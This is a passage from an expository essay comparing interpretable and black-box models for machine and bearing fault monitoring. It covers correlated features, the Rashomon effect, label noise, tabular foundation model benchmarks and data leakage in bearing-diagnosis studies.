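So far each contribution has at least been unambiguous, given the model. That fails when features are strongly correlated. Suppose the plant mounts two sensors, A and B, on the same bearing housing, and in all past data they have given the same fault-frequency amplitude. Any two weights that add up to 0.9 then give the same predictions. *On identification in ill-posed linear regression* (2025) points out that there are infinitely many such solutions and that the weights lose their intended meaning. Here are three of them, for the bearing whose amplitude is 4.0 on both sensors:

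| Weights on A and B | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Probability of a fault | Probability with A's term removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 67% | 5% |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 67% | 26% |
| 1.9 and −1.0 | 7.6 | −4.0 | 67% | 0.1% |

An operator who learns that sensor A has come loose will get one of three very different answers, all misleading, depending on which model the plant installed. Sensor B still reads 4.0, and because the two sensors' readings have always matched, that is the best available estimate of what A should show. Substituting 4.0 for A's reading brings the probability back to 67%.

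Features are rarely identical in practice, but nearly identical ones can still make a model's weights hard to interpret. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, fitted linear models with 81 features of a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. Across repeated samples of 810 materials, many weights varied by as much as their average size or more. With samples of about 16,000, the weights were stable and the model predicted new materials well. But the larger samples did not make the weights easier to interpret. The mean atomic mass and the geometric mean of atomic mass, which are almost the same quantity, still had weights of opposite sign.

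Engineers can check for this with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict. Correlation multiplies the variance of the feature's weight by this factor. If the other features predict 90% of the variation, the factor is 10, which statisticians often treat as a warning of severe correlation. One of the largest weights in the superconductor model belonged to a feature with a factor of around 10,000.

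A common remedy is ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights during training. It would give sensors A and B a weight of 0.45 each, because 0.45² + 0.45² is half of 0.9². In the superconductor data, it made the weights much steadier and removed most of the conflicting signs. But Sharma and colleagues warn that changing the strength of the penalty can drastically change the pattern of weights while hardly changing the predictions, so the explanation operators see depends partly on a technical setting that few of them have heard of.

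Additive models with curves have the same weakness. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated data in which the outcome depended directly on three features. A model with those three had an average error of 0.528 on test data. When they replaced one of the three with a feature they had used in generating it, the error was 0.539, with a spread of about 0.01 between runs. The two models explain the data differently but are almost equally accurate. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, had proposed a penalty that discourages correlated contributions, and found that it reduced accuracy only slightly. Zhang and colleagues reply that if two features are identical, the penalised model will choose one arbitrarily. They urge restraint in calling additive models suitable for safety-critical work, and would rather show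 experts several good models than one.

Monitoring displays can often avoid this problem by grouping correlated features. A and B together contribute 3.6 in every row of the table above, so a display that showed only their total would look the same whichever weights the model used. Envelope peaks at a fault rate and its multiples could also share one line, since one pit causes them all. Grouping works less well when correlated features call for different responses. If a bearing's temperature and vibration have always risen together, the operator will still want to know which one set off the alarm, because temperature suggests a problem with the grease and vibration a problem with the ring. To divide the weight between them, engineers need data in which the two don't rise together, such as readings from a sound bearing on hot days.

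### Too many readable parts

The social workers' risk score was a weighted sum like the bearing model, but with more than 400 terms. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Software can list the largest contributions first, but a short list may mislead. If the top five of 400 terms add 2 points to a score and the other 395 subtract an average of 0.01 each, the small terms take off almost 4 points. Someone who sees only the top five will think the case scored high.

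Using more inputs also creates more chances for data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, many of which people type in by hand. Rudin calculates that if 1% of the entries are wrong, more than half of all assessments will contain at least one error. With three inputs and the same error rate, about 3% of assessments would.

A random forest has a different problem, even if every feature in it is familiar. A single tree's decisions are fairly easy for an operator to follow. Lipton points out that a tree can be much larger than the path any one case takes through it, so the operator may be able to read the dozen steps behind a decision even when the tree has thousands of tests, too many for anyone to survey. That path may be enough for the operator, but an engineer looking for blind spots needs the whole tree.

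With a forest, the operator also has no single path to follow, because a typical forest has 500 trees and each reading takes a path through every one. Kurtosis may appear in hundreds of tests, with different cut-offs and after different earlier tests, so no single number or curve describes its effect. If 335 trees vote "faulty" and 165 vote "healthy", the forest reports 67%, the same figure as the bearing formula. But the operator with the bad speed sensor cannot simply subtract the sensor's contribution from that figure and would have to run all 500 trees again.

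Condensing a trained forest into a simpler model does not reliably solve this. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods of doing so on 67 public datasets and 11 simulations, and found none that was best overall. They warn that a simplified model can closely match a forest's predictions while using different features. In two simulations, the forest's most typical single tree came closest to using the same features as the forest but matched its predictions worst.

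### What constraints restore

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by restricting the model before training it. The most obvious restriction is sparsity, which means allowing only a few terms so that people can again work the model by hand. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2020) describes a method developed partly at the research arm of Safran, the aerospace company. The method grows a forest of shallow trees, keeps the rules that recur most often and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. On Los Angeles ozone data, about 9,000 trees yielded 11 rules with one or two conditions each. The most frequent rule predicts an ozone level of 7 if the temperature is below 65°F and 19 otherwise.

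Correlated features also cause a problem for sparse methods, which may keep only one of two similar features and can keep a different one each time they are fitted. Bénard and colleagues therefore ask for a list of rules that is stable as well as simple, so that two samples of data lead to largely the same list. They also forbid negative weights, which overlapping rules would otherwise receive, as sensor B did in the last row of the table.

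A monotonic constraint prevents the score from falling when a given feature rises and the others stay the same. With this constraint on fault-frequency amplitude, the operator can be certain that if only the amplitude has risen since yesterday, today's score is not lower. The constraint can apply to a model of any size, including boosted trees too complex for anyone to follow, so it does not make the calculation itself understandable. The loss in performance can be small. In the lending and bankruptcy data that Dervovic and colleagues used, such constraints lowered the AUROC of boosted trees by an estimated 0.2 points. But engineers have to be sure that risk does rise with the feature. Kurtosis may fall as damage spreads, so requiring the score never to fall as kurtosis rises could give a badly worn bearing a lower score than one with a fresh pit.

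With additive curves, an operator can still read each feature's contribution off a chart, even when both high and low values are dangerous, as with a patient's temperature. But the curves cannot express interactions, in which the meaning of one feature depends on another. For example, falling kurtosis is a good sign if RMS is steady but a bad sign if RMS is climbing, and a separate curve for each feature has to average over the two situations. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* warns that the individual curves may then absorb part of the interaction misleadingly. Adding terms for pairs of features deals with this but makes the model longer, since ten features form 45 pairs and 400 form 79,800.

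Leaving out a real interaction harms the explanation as well as the prediction. Bénard and colleagues argue that an interpretable model much less accurate than the best black box is misleading because it has missed some pattern in the data. An operator could follow every step of such a model and still misunderstand what is happening in the machine.

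## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that a model usually has to be complicated to be accurate. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that this is not true in general. If Breiman was right, a hospital that insists on alarms its nurses can understand will miss more deteriorations, or raise more false alarms, than it has to, but if Rudin is right, it will often lose no accuracy.

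### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He wrote, "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. His random forests predicted better but were unreadable.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, disagreed in a comment published with the paper. On one set of credit data, his models with 27 to 36 features all did equally well on test cases, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

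In her earlier paper, Rudin called it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim covers only tabular data that has meaningful features and that analysts have cleaned and prepared. She argues that on such data, logistic regression and rule lists often do about as well as boosted trees, random forests and neural networks.

She attributes Breiman's experience partly to the simple models of his time. A linear model has to change the predicted score for reoffending by the same amount with each year of age. The real risk falls and then levels off, and an additive model can fit that curve. Breiman's own tree-building algorithm, CART, dates from 1984. It adds one test at a time and doesn't revisit earlier choices, so it can miss a better tree that starts with a less promising test. Newer algorithms search for the best small tree as a whole.

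### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from another of Breiman's observations, that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's film, in which four characters describe the same crime differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give it an exact form. Take a class F of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let L(f) be the error of model f on the training data. If f* is the model with the lowest error and θ is a small margin, the Rashomon set is

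{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}.

If the best tree is wrong on 20% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree that is wrong on at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to the set.

A large Rashomon set tends to contain a simple model for the following reason:

1. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one close by, within a distance δ. Two models are close if they give similar outputs.
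2. Call all the models within δ of a given model a ball. If the Rashomon set is large enough, several balls fit inside it without overlapping.
3. Each ball contains at least one simple model. Since the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set, that simple model is nearly as accurate as the best complex one.

Four such balls guarantee at least four good simple models. The argument also requires the error to change gradually between neighbouring models, because otherwise a simple model could be close to a good one and still be bad.

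In one example, Semenova and colleagues treat the simple models as a random draw from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, a class of 526 simple models has a 99% chance of containing one that nearly matches the best complex model. If only 0.1% are good, the class needs 5,156 models for the same chance.

They acknowledge that a random draw is artificial, which could be a serious problem for a monitor because simple models of one family can all share the same limitation. For example, additive models with only single-feature curves all miss interactions, such as the one between kurtosis and RMS. If a fault shows only through that interaction, searching through more of these models will not help.

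Nobody can check in advance whether the set contains a simple model that will also do well on future cases, because that depends on data nobody has yet. But there is an indirect sign. If very different algorithms do about equally well on the same data, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate this with credit data that FICO, as Fair Isaac now calls itself, released for a competition on explaining black boxes. These are average results over ten test portions of the data:

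| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 75.7% |
| Boosted trees | 78.9% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 79.2% |
| Logistic regression | 80.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 80.6% |

A single decision tree with seven leaves was right about 72% of the time, as were the boosted trees. Accuracy varied by two or three percentage points from one portion of the data to another, so the ranking of the top models means little, but there is no sign that more complex models were more accurate.

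The models reached these similar scores by relying on features to different degrees. Scrambling one feature, an outside estimate of the borrower's credit risk, increased the prediction loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of logistic regression by only 2%. The Rashomon effect is therefore a problem for anyone who wants explanations, because a bank could replace one good model with an equally accurate one and have to give many applicants different reasons for the same refusal.

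### How noise enlarges the set

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace large Rashomon sets to noise in the outcomes. An outcome is noisy if cases with identical features can turn out differently, as when two patients have the same vital signs and only one deteriorates. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next.
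2. Models therefore do worse on new data than on the data that trained them, because they have partly learned the noise.
3. An analyst who tests on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models come close to the best one, and there may be an even simpler model among them.

Label noise can make models look more alike than they are. Suppose model A is wrong on 5% of cases and model B on 10%, and 20% of the labels are then flipped at random. A model now counts as wrong if it was right and the label flipped, or if it was wrong and the label stayed the same. A's measured error is therefore 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 23%, and B's is 26%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. The uncertainty also grows, with the standard error of A's result rising from 0.7 to 1.3 points on 1,000 test cases.

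Whether the gap between the models has really narrowed depends on the source of the noise. If chance events changed the actual outcomes, the two models are only three points apart. But if someone recorded the wrong outcomes, A still catches more real faults than B, and the test understates its advantage. Maintenance records can contain such errors because a mechanic may replace a bearing without cutting it open to see what was wrong. Semenova and colleagues count both chance events and recording errors as noise, and cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong or random. Near-equal scores on badly labelled data are weak evidence that a plant can choose the simpler model without losing accuracy.

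Their experiments support the steps. As they added noise to four datasets, the trees that performed best on held-out data became shallower. Across 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as the class became more complex, and across 12, the number of good trees tended to rise with noise. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on such experiments rather than tight proofs. A simpler model may also still be too complex to interpret. In one experiment noise reduced the best number of boosted trees, but an operator could not follow a model with 100 trees or one with 500.

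### Which kind of problem monitoring is

Rudin makes an exception to her claim for image recognition, where complex neural networks dominate and the labels have almost no noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. The same is true of language. On noisy problems, she writes, such networks have made no comparable difference "because they can't". Rudin and colleagues add that good models can be extremely rare if a complicated rule produces the labels without noise. Clean labels do not always require a complex model, though. Almost any method can read the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, because the classes are far apart.

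Monitoring includes problems of both kinds. Whether a patient will deteriorate tomorrow, or a truck part will fail within weeks, depends partly on events that have not happened yet, so the outcome is noisy whatever the inputs. Recognising existing damage is more like image recognition. A bearing either has a pit or does not, and a pit leaves a trace in the vibration.

The choice of inputs can also make a clean problem noisy. The bearing monitor in the earlier worked example had no feature for the inner ring, so a bearing with a small pit there might give nearly the same three numbers as an undamaged one. No model using only those numbers, however complex, could then reliably tell the two apart, even if the raw vibration clearly shows the difference. So when a simple and a complex model do equally well on expert-designed features, the reason may be that the features left out something important.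 To find out, engineers have to compare the simple model with a black box that uses the raw signal, as researchers have done with bearings.

When faults are rare, a small margin in overall error can also hide many misses. A model that labels every truck in Scania's test set healthy is wrong on only 2.8% of them, so it belongs to the Rashomon set if the margin is three points. The set can be defined with other measures of error, and weighting each mistake by Scania's costs would show how poor this model is. But the theorems about noisy labels count all mistakes equally, so they do not show that noise makes simple models competitive when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

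### The power grid and the three-rule list

Much of Rudin's confidence comes from practice. In 2007 she began working on power-grid maintenance in New York City, where her team had to predict manhole fires and explosions. The data included dispatchers' trouble tickets, inspection reports and cable records dating back to the nineteenth century. Rudin reports that on a fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

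The power engineers could understand the logistic regression, however, and their comments led the team to correct the data and drop false assumptions. Performance then improved significantly, and the most accurate models the team found were sparse ones with meaningful features. Rudin concludes that interpretability can lead to better accuracy.

This is her own account, and it gives no figure for the improvement. It also doesn't establish which model to install at the end. A team could use logistic regression to find the errors in its data, then train boosted trees on the corrected data, which would benefit them too. The New York case therefore supports building an interpretable model during development more than it supports relying on one in service.

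Her other well-known example is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS, the courts' program.

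An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ · (number of rules).

λ sets how heavily complexity is penalized. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule prevents at least one error in every 100 cases. CORELS can prove that no other rule list does better on this measure, and it took less than a minute on the Florida data.

COMPAS uses 130 factors, but it is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin says its documentation suggests people could follow it if the company published it. Its comparison with the three-rule model therefore shows that courts may be accepting secrecy without gaining accuracy, but it is not clear evidence against complexity. Rudin also observes that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predict reoffending about equally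 well, which bears more directly on the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Reoffending is a very noisy outcome, however, and her theory predicts that simple models will do well on such outcomes.

### Comparisons across many datasets

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, from January 2026, compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. Nine of the methods predicted numbers in 137 datasets, and seven sorted cases into two classes in the other 79. In classification, the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns its curves by boosting, performed slightly better than the others. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent, did poorly. The other five methods performed similarly, and no measured property of the datasets, including size, reliably predicted which method would perform best.

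The benchmark also casts some doubt on Rudin's explanation for the low marks Breiman gave trees. An algorithm she helped develop, which searches for the best small tree as a whole, produced more compact trees than the older step-by-step method. But its predictions were slightly worse, and training took about a hundred times as long. It was also particularly sensitive to class imbalance, which is a concern for monitors because faults are rare.

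The benchmark included no black boxes, so it can help an engineer choose an interpretable model but not estimate how much accuracy that choice loses. Meanwhile, the strongest black boxes for tables have changed. They now include tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. Given the labelled cases for a new problem and a case to classify, such a model outputs a prediction without further training. The best-known family is TabPFN.

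Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a continuing contest for models of this and other types on 51 datasets, which they picked by hand from 1,053. They rate the models with the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in a single match. In 2025 foundation models did best on small datasets, while boosted trees remained strong contenders overall. By October 2026 the foundation models had moved well ahead, as the ratings in *TabAbax* (2026) show for the original 51 datasets and for a larger collection of 142:

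| Model | Type | Elo, 51 datasets | Elo, 142 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | Foundation model | 1,781 | 1,274 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | Foundation model | 1,577 | 1,176 |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 1,113 |

These ratings imply that TabFM would beat LightGBM on about 89% of datasets like those in the first collection and 67% of datasets like those in the second. But a model can win often by small margins. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives an idea of their size, reporting average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost over 49 classification datasets.

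This progress matters for Rudin's case because the tests she cites compare simple models with boosted trees, forests and ordinary neural networks. A model that matches boosted trees may no longer match the best black box. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUROC than CatBoost, a leading type of boosted trees, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. If the two were equally good, TabPFN-3 would win on at least 13 about once in 1,100 tries. Lending is one of the noisy fields where Rudin expects complexity not to help, so her claim that neural networks cannot do better on noisy problems is too strong, although the gain on each dataset may be small.

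The result is the opposite in intensive care. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scored 0.819 and TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 on MIMIC, a large collection of intensive-care records. On eICU, another such collection, they scored 0.792 and 0.759. One possible reason is noise. *TabAbax* removed artificial tables with unpredictable outcomes from its model's training data, and warns that the model may do worse on real data with weak signals and a lot of noise. It also warns that mislabelled examples can degrade such models' predictions without any visible sign.

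Newer interpretable models may narrow the accuracy gap. In its developers' own tests, the neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) outperformed standard interpretable models on nearly every dataset and came close to the performance of boosted trees. However, it learns its own features, so an operator would still have to find out what they mean.

All these results are only a rough guide for monitoring. The original TabArena excluded data with a time order, data with several records from the same subject, anomaly detection, and datasets with fewer than 500 training cases. Data from a typical machine monitor has most of these characteristics, since it consists of successive readings from the same few machines and includes only a handful of faults. A buyer needs a comparison on their own monitoring task. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions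 to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

### The labour behind the features

These comparisons all start from a finished table of features, and the scores do not reflect the work of producing it. Rudin's claim of equal accuracy depends on that work because it applies only to data with meaningful features. To produce such features for a bearing, someone has to know that a pit in the outer ring causes impacts at a certain rate, find the bearing's dimensions, and check that the shaft-speed sensor works.

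*TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) shows how much good features can help a simple model. It compares classifiers whose inputs are embeddings, lists of numbers that a large neural network computes from data such as images. With the longest embeddings, logistic regression was right 87.2% of the time and TabPFN 85.8%. With the shortest, logistic regression was right 80.0% of the time and TabPFN 81.0%. Logistic regression did well with only a weighted sum because the neural network had already extracted the useful information from the data. But nobody knows what the numbers in an embedding mean, so an operator can't check the simple model's reasoning. In a monitor with understandable features, experts have to design features that capture this information themselves.

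The simple model's probabilities were also less reliable. Its calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency, was about 6.4 points, compared with about 3.5 for TabPFN. The difference could matter even when accuracy is equal, because setting a cost-based alarm threshold requires accurate probabilities.

Fitting an interpretable model to a finished table of data can be quick. Rudin and colleagues report that modern algorithms took about three seconds to find an additive model with 11 features for the FICO data and eight seconds for the tree with seven end points. The work people have to do takes longer. Rudin grants that a black box is much easier to build when the data are clean and complete, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models. Rudin and colleagues recommend first finding out how well a black box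 performs and then trying to match it with an interpretable model, so a team that follows their advice has to build both.

This burden is lighter when more machines can share the features. Suppose designing and checking them takes 400 hours for each type of machine. A water company with 200 identical pumps would spend two hours per pump. A factory with 40 types of machine and five of each would spend 80 hours per machine, or 16,000 hours in all, and might reasonably prefer a network that learns from the raw signals.

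That network also requires labour, because it usually needs more labelled faults and an expert may have to take a machine apart to confirm each one. If the network works from expert-designed features, as most of the ward monitors do, it needs the same preparation as the interpretable model. The work of designing features is therefore a disadvantage of the interpretable model only where a black box can reach the same accuracy without them.

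## Machine vibration: expert features tested against deep learning

A neural network can take a bearing's raw vibration as input, so bearings offer a direct test of whether a black box can work without expert-designed features such as envelope peaks. *FreqCondNorm* (2026) reports that deep learning (training networks with many layers) often exceeds 99% accuracy on public collections of bearing recordings. But most of these scores come from tests on bearings that also appeared in the training data. On new bearings the networks do much worse, and a classifier with expert features sometimes beats them.

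### How a test leaks

Data leakage is a testing flaw that lets a model use information it would not have in practice. In bearing research, it usually comes from how laboratories make their recordings. They mount a damaged bearing on a test rig, record some seconds of vibration under each of several loads, and cut the recordings into short segments. Researchers then train a classifier on some segments and test it on the rest.

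If researchers shuffle the segments before splitting them into training and test sets, pieces of the same recording end up in both. Each bearing's vibration has characteristics unrelated to damage, so a network can learn to identify the bearing and associate it with its fault. This shortcut raises the test score but is useless in a plant, where the monitor has to judge bearings whose condition is unknown.

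Splitting the Case Western recordings by load fails, although it looks stricter, because the university ran each faulty bearing at every load, as Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024) explain in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*. A network trained on two loads and tested on a third is still tested on the same bearings. Rosa and colleagues cite an experiment by Hendriks and colleagues in which networks were right 95% of the time when the recordings were split by load, but only 53% when they were split by the size of the pit. In this collection, a different size means a different bearing. Even that split left some leakage, because the university recorded only one pair of healthy bearings and Hendriks had to use it for both training and testing.

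A drop from 95% to 53% does not prove that leakage was to blame, since a split by bearing also leaves fewer bearings to learn from. Vieira and colleagues removed this doubt by keeping each trained network fixed and changing only the test recordings. These are their average AUROCs on recordings from Paderborn University, for networks that received the vibration in three different forms:

| Test recordings | Raw signal | Ordinary spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
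|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 54.3% | 61.3% | 77.0% |
| Known bearings, new operating condition | 86.9% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| Known bearings, repeat of a known condition | 98.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| The unused last quarter of the training recordings | 98.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The raw-signal network was nearly perfect on new recordings of bearings from its training set, but barely better than chance on bearings it had not been trained on. Leakage, caused by using the same bearings for training and testing, also obscured which input was best. The ordinary spectrum did best when only the operating condition was new, but the envelope spectrum led by almost 16 points when the bearings were new.

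A simulation by the same team shows how leakage can reverse the ranking of two models. It has 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three features respond to damage, with a mean of 0 in healthy bearings and 1.5 in faulty ones, and a standard deviation of 1. Another 48 features each identify one bearing and carry no information about damage. The best possible classifier for new bearings averages the three damage features and flags a bearing if the average is above 0.75. That average has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or 0.58, so the threshold is 1.3 standard deviations from each group's mean and the classifier is right 90.3% of the time.

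Logistic regression beat this ceiling when the test samples came from bearings in the training set, which is possible only by memorising. It also scored higher on those samples than a decision tree with at most three levels. The tree did better on new bearings, provided that training had included at least four bearings. It memorised less because three levels of tests can use only a few of the 48 markers. Logistic regression is easy to interpret, so using an interpretable model does not protect against leakage.

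### How common the flaw was

Vieira and colleagues cite a review of studies from 2008 to 2020, which found that 40 of the 41 studies using the Case Western recordings had a design open to this bias. A later review of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 found that six split their data rigorously. The team then examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight had split the data at random, nine by operating condition or a similar setting, and one gave no details. None had split by bearing, and all 18 reported results above 94%. The sample is small, and the team drew only ten of the papers at random, from a single journal.

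Some recent papers still don't separate training and test data by bearing. *Neural Factorization-based Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2025) set aside 20% of its Case Western samples for testing, balanced by fault type but not separated by bearing. *Lightweight Time-Frequency Vibration Sensing for Consumer Device Condition Monitoring* (2026) separates the Paderborn recordings by bearing but the Case Western ones by load. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) openly acknowledges the limit, describing its Case Western results as a test of changed operating conditions, not of independent bearings.

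Expert features do not prevent leakage between training and test sets. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) calculated features such as RMS and kurtosis over windows that overlapped by half, then shuffled the windows before splitting them. This put near-duplicates in both sets, which the researchers noticed only when they audited their own work. Their corrected test holds out a whole operating condition. That removes the duplicates, but if a laboratory recorded one bearing under several conditions, the bearing can still appear in both sets.

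Vieira and colleagues suspect that leakage has inflated the reputation of deep learning in particular, because a model with more parameters can memorise more. Their own comparison between deep networks and expert features is the best evidence on whether they are right.

### The comparison on new bearings

They used four public collections of bearing data and put each bearing's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. The University of Ottawa recorded 20 bearings, each when healthy, then with slight damage, and then with severe damage. They took 17 bearings from the Paderborn collection, 11 of which had developed real damage in accelerated wear tests. The Case Western data covered 18 bearings with artificial pits and two healthy ones. The Hanoi University of Science and Technology data covered 33 bearings, 14 of which had two artificial faults at once.

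Most earlier studies assigned each recording to one class, such as healthy, inner ring, outer ring or ball. Vieira and colleagues instead classified each fault separately as present or absent, so a model could report two faults together. This also eased the shortage of healthy bearings, because a bearing with a damaged inner ring can serve as a negative example when a model is trained to detect outer-ring damage. In one experiment on the Hanoi data, they removed all double faults from the training set. A random forest that classified each fault separately still reached an average AUROC of 74.8% on a test set that included double faults, while a forest that assigned each recording to a single class could not report them.

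The forest had 200 trees. Its expert features were RMS, kurtosis, the envelope peaks (at up to five times each fault rate), the difference between the highest and lowest readings, skewness (how lopsided the readings are) and the crest factor (the highest peak divided by RMS). A support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, used the same features.

For the deep-learning side the team compared five convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters along their input, and kept the one that did best on the Ottawa data. It has about 172,000 parameters. They gave it the raw signal, the ordinary spectrum and the envelope spectrum in turn. After choosing the settings of each model on a few splits of the bearings, they retrained it on 100 others and averaged the results over splits and types of fault:

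| Average AUROC on new bearings | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, raw signal | 90.7% | 55.1% | 63.2% | **76.9%** |
| Network, ordinary spectrum | **93.1%** | 63.9% | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| Network, envelope spectrum | 89.9% | **79.6%** | **74.5%** | 74.3% |
| Random forest, expert features | **85.6%** | **69.8%** | **85.1%** | **80.5%** |
| Support vector machine, expert features | 81.3% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 74.6% |

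Bold marks the best result for each approach. The network scored 7.5 points higher than the forest on the Ottawa data and 9.8 higher on Paderborn. The forest scored 10.5 points higher on Case Western and 3.6 higher on Hanoi.

On the Paderborn data, the network scored 55.1% with the raw signal, well below the forest. It beat the forest, scoring 79.6%, when given the envelope spectrum, which vibration specialists devised to expose repeated impacts. Calculating the spectrum requires choosing a frequency band but not knowing the shaft speed or the bearing's dimensions, so a plant with poor records could still use it. An operator could look at the same spectrum but would not know how the network used it to classify the signal. On the Ottawa and Hanoi data, the network did better without the envelope spectrum.

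### How far the scores can be trusted

The results varied widely with the choice of test bearings. On Paderborn, the standard deviation across the 100 splits was 13 points for the best network and 16 for the forest, more than the gap between them. Running more splits would not establish which is better, because every split rearranges the same 17 bearings and tests outer-ring detection on only two bearings with that fault. For the same reason, *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition* (2026), which also tests on Paderborn, counts its fifteen bearings as fifteen test units per operating condition, not as 120 windows of signal.

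The network's clearest win may be partly due to the Ottawa data. *When Labels Are Scarce* lists a correlation between manufacturer and type of fault among the limitations of these recordings. A network could therefore score higher by recognising the manufacturer, even on bearings that were not in its training data. Vieira and colleagues also used the Ottawa data to select the network and to tune the random changes they made to its training signals, then tested that design on three other collections for which it had not been chosen.

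Training on more bearings improved results on all four collections. On the Ottawa data, this held even when the team kept the total number of training samples about constant. They speculate that networks would learn more general signs of damage from more varied data. But the number of bearings does not explain which method did better. With 12 faulty bearings to train on in each collection, the network outperformed the expert features on Ottawa but not on Case Western, and it outperformed them on Paderborn with only 7. The Ottawa bearings offered more variety, since each appeared with two levels of damage. The network tested here is modest, with 172,000 parameters, and networks that train on many collections at once may give different results. *FreqCondNorm* mentions one, UniFault, with 6.9 million samples from ten bearing datasets.

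All of these monitors would raise enough false alarms to be a nuisance. With the threshold set to catch 90% of inner-ring faults, the forest raised false alarms on 27% of the other Case Western recordings. At those rates, a plant with 1,000 bearings, ten of which have a damaged inner ring, would get nine true alarms and about 267 false ones. The best network on Paderborn had a false-alarm rate of 24% for the inner ring and 60% for the outer ring. On the Ottawa data, the network's rate was 7% to 9% for rings and balls and 46% for the cage.

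The comparison only partly supports the claim that an interpretable model gives up little accuracy. It shows that expert features can compete with those a network learns, but the forest that used them had 200 trees, too many for an operator to follow. The team did not test an additive model, a short rule list or a plain logistic regression on the same features. Those models might match the forest or fall well short of it. An engineer could test them with little extra work, since the features would already exist.

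The features also require someone to supply the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions, and the team had to train a separate forest for each type of fault, whereas one network handled them all. For plants that want to run their own comparison, Vieira and colleagues recommend splitting the data by sensor if nobody has recorded where each bearing was. Sensors close together pick up vibration from each other's bearings, so they should stay on the same side of the split. If the monitor will be used on new machines, plants should hold back whole machines for the test.

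### Features that software selects and features that experts group

An earlier study, *Comparing AutoML and Deep Learning Methods for Condition Monitoring* (Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider, 2023), found similarly mixed results on a wider range of equipment. It compared four types of neural network with software that tries 70 combinations of feature extraction, feature selection and classifier, and keeps the best. The eight tasks included bearings, a hydraulic system and an electromechanical cylinder. Under random splits, all the models were almost perfect on six tasks. When the researchers held out a whole group, such as one operating condition or one device, accuracy stayed near-perfect on only one task and no method was best overall. The software's best combination came first or a close second on every task except recognising human activities from phone data.

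Two things inflate these figures. The software's score is the best of 70 attempts, selected using the same cross-validation that measured it. For the Case Western and Paderborn bearings, the cross-validation groups were operating conditions, so the same bearings still appeared in both training and test data. The cylinder is a fairer test because each group was a different device.

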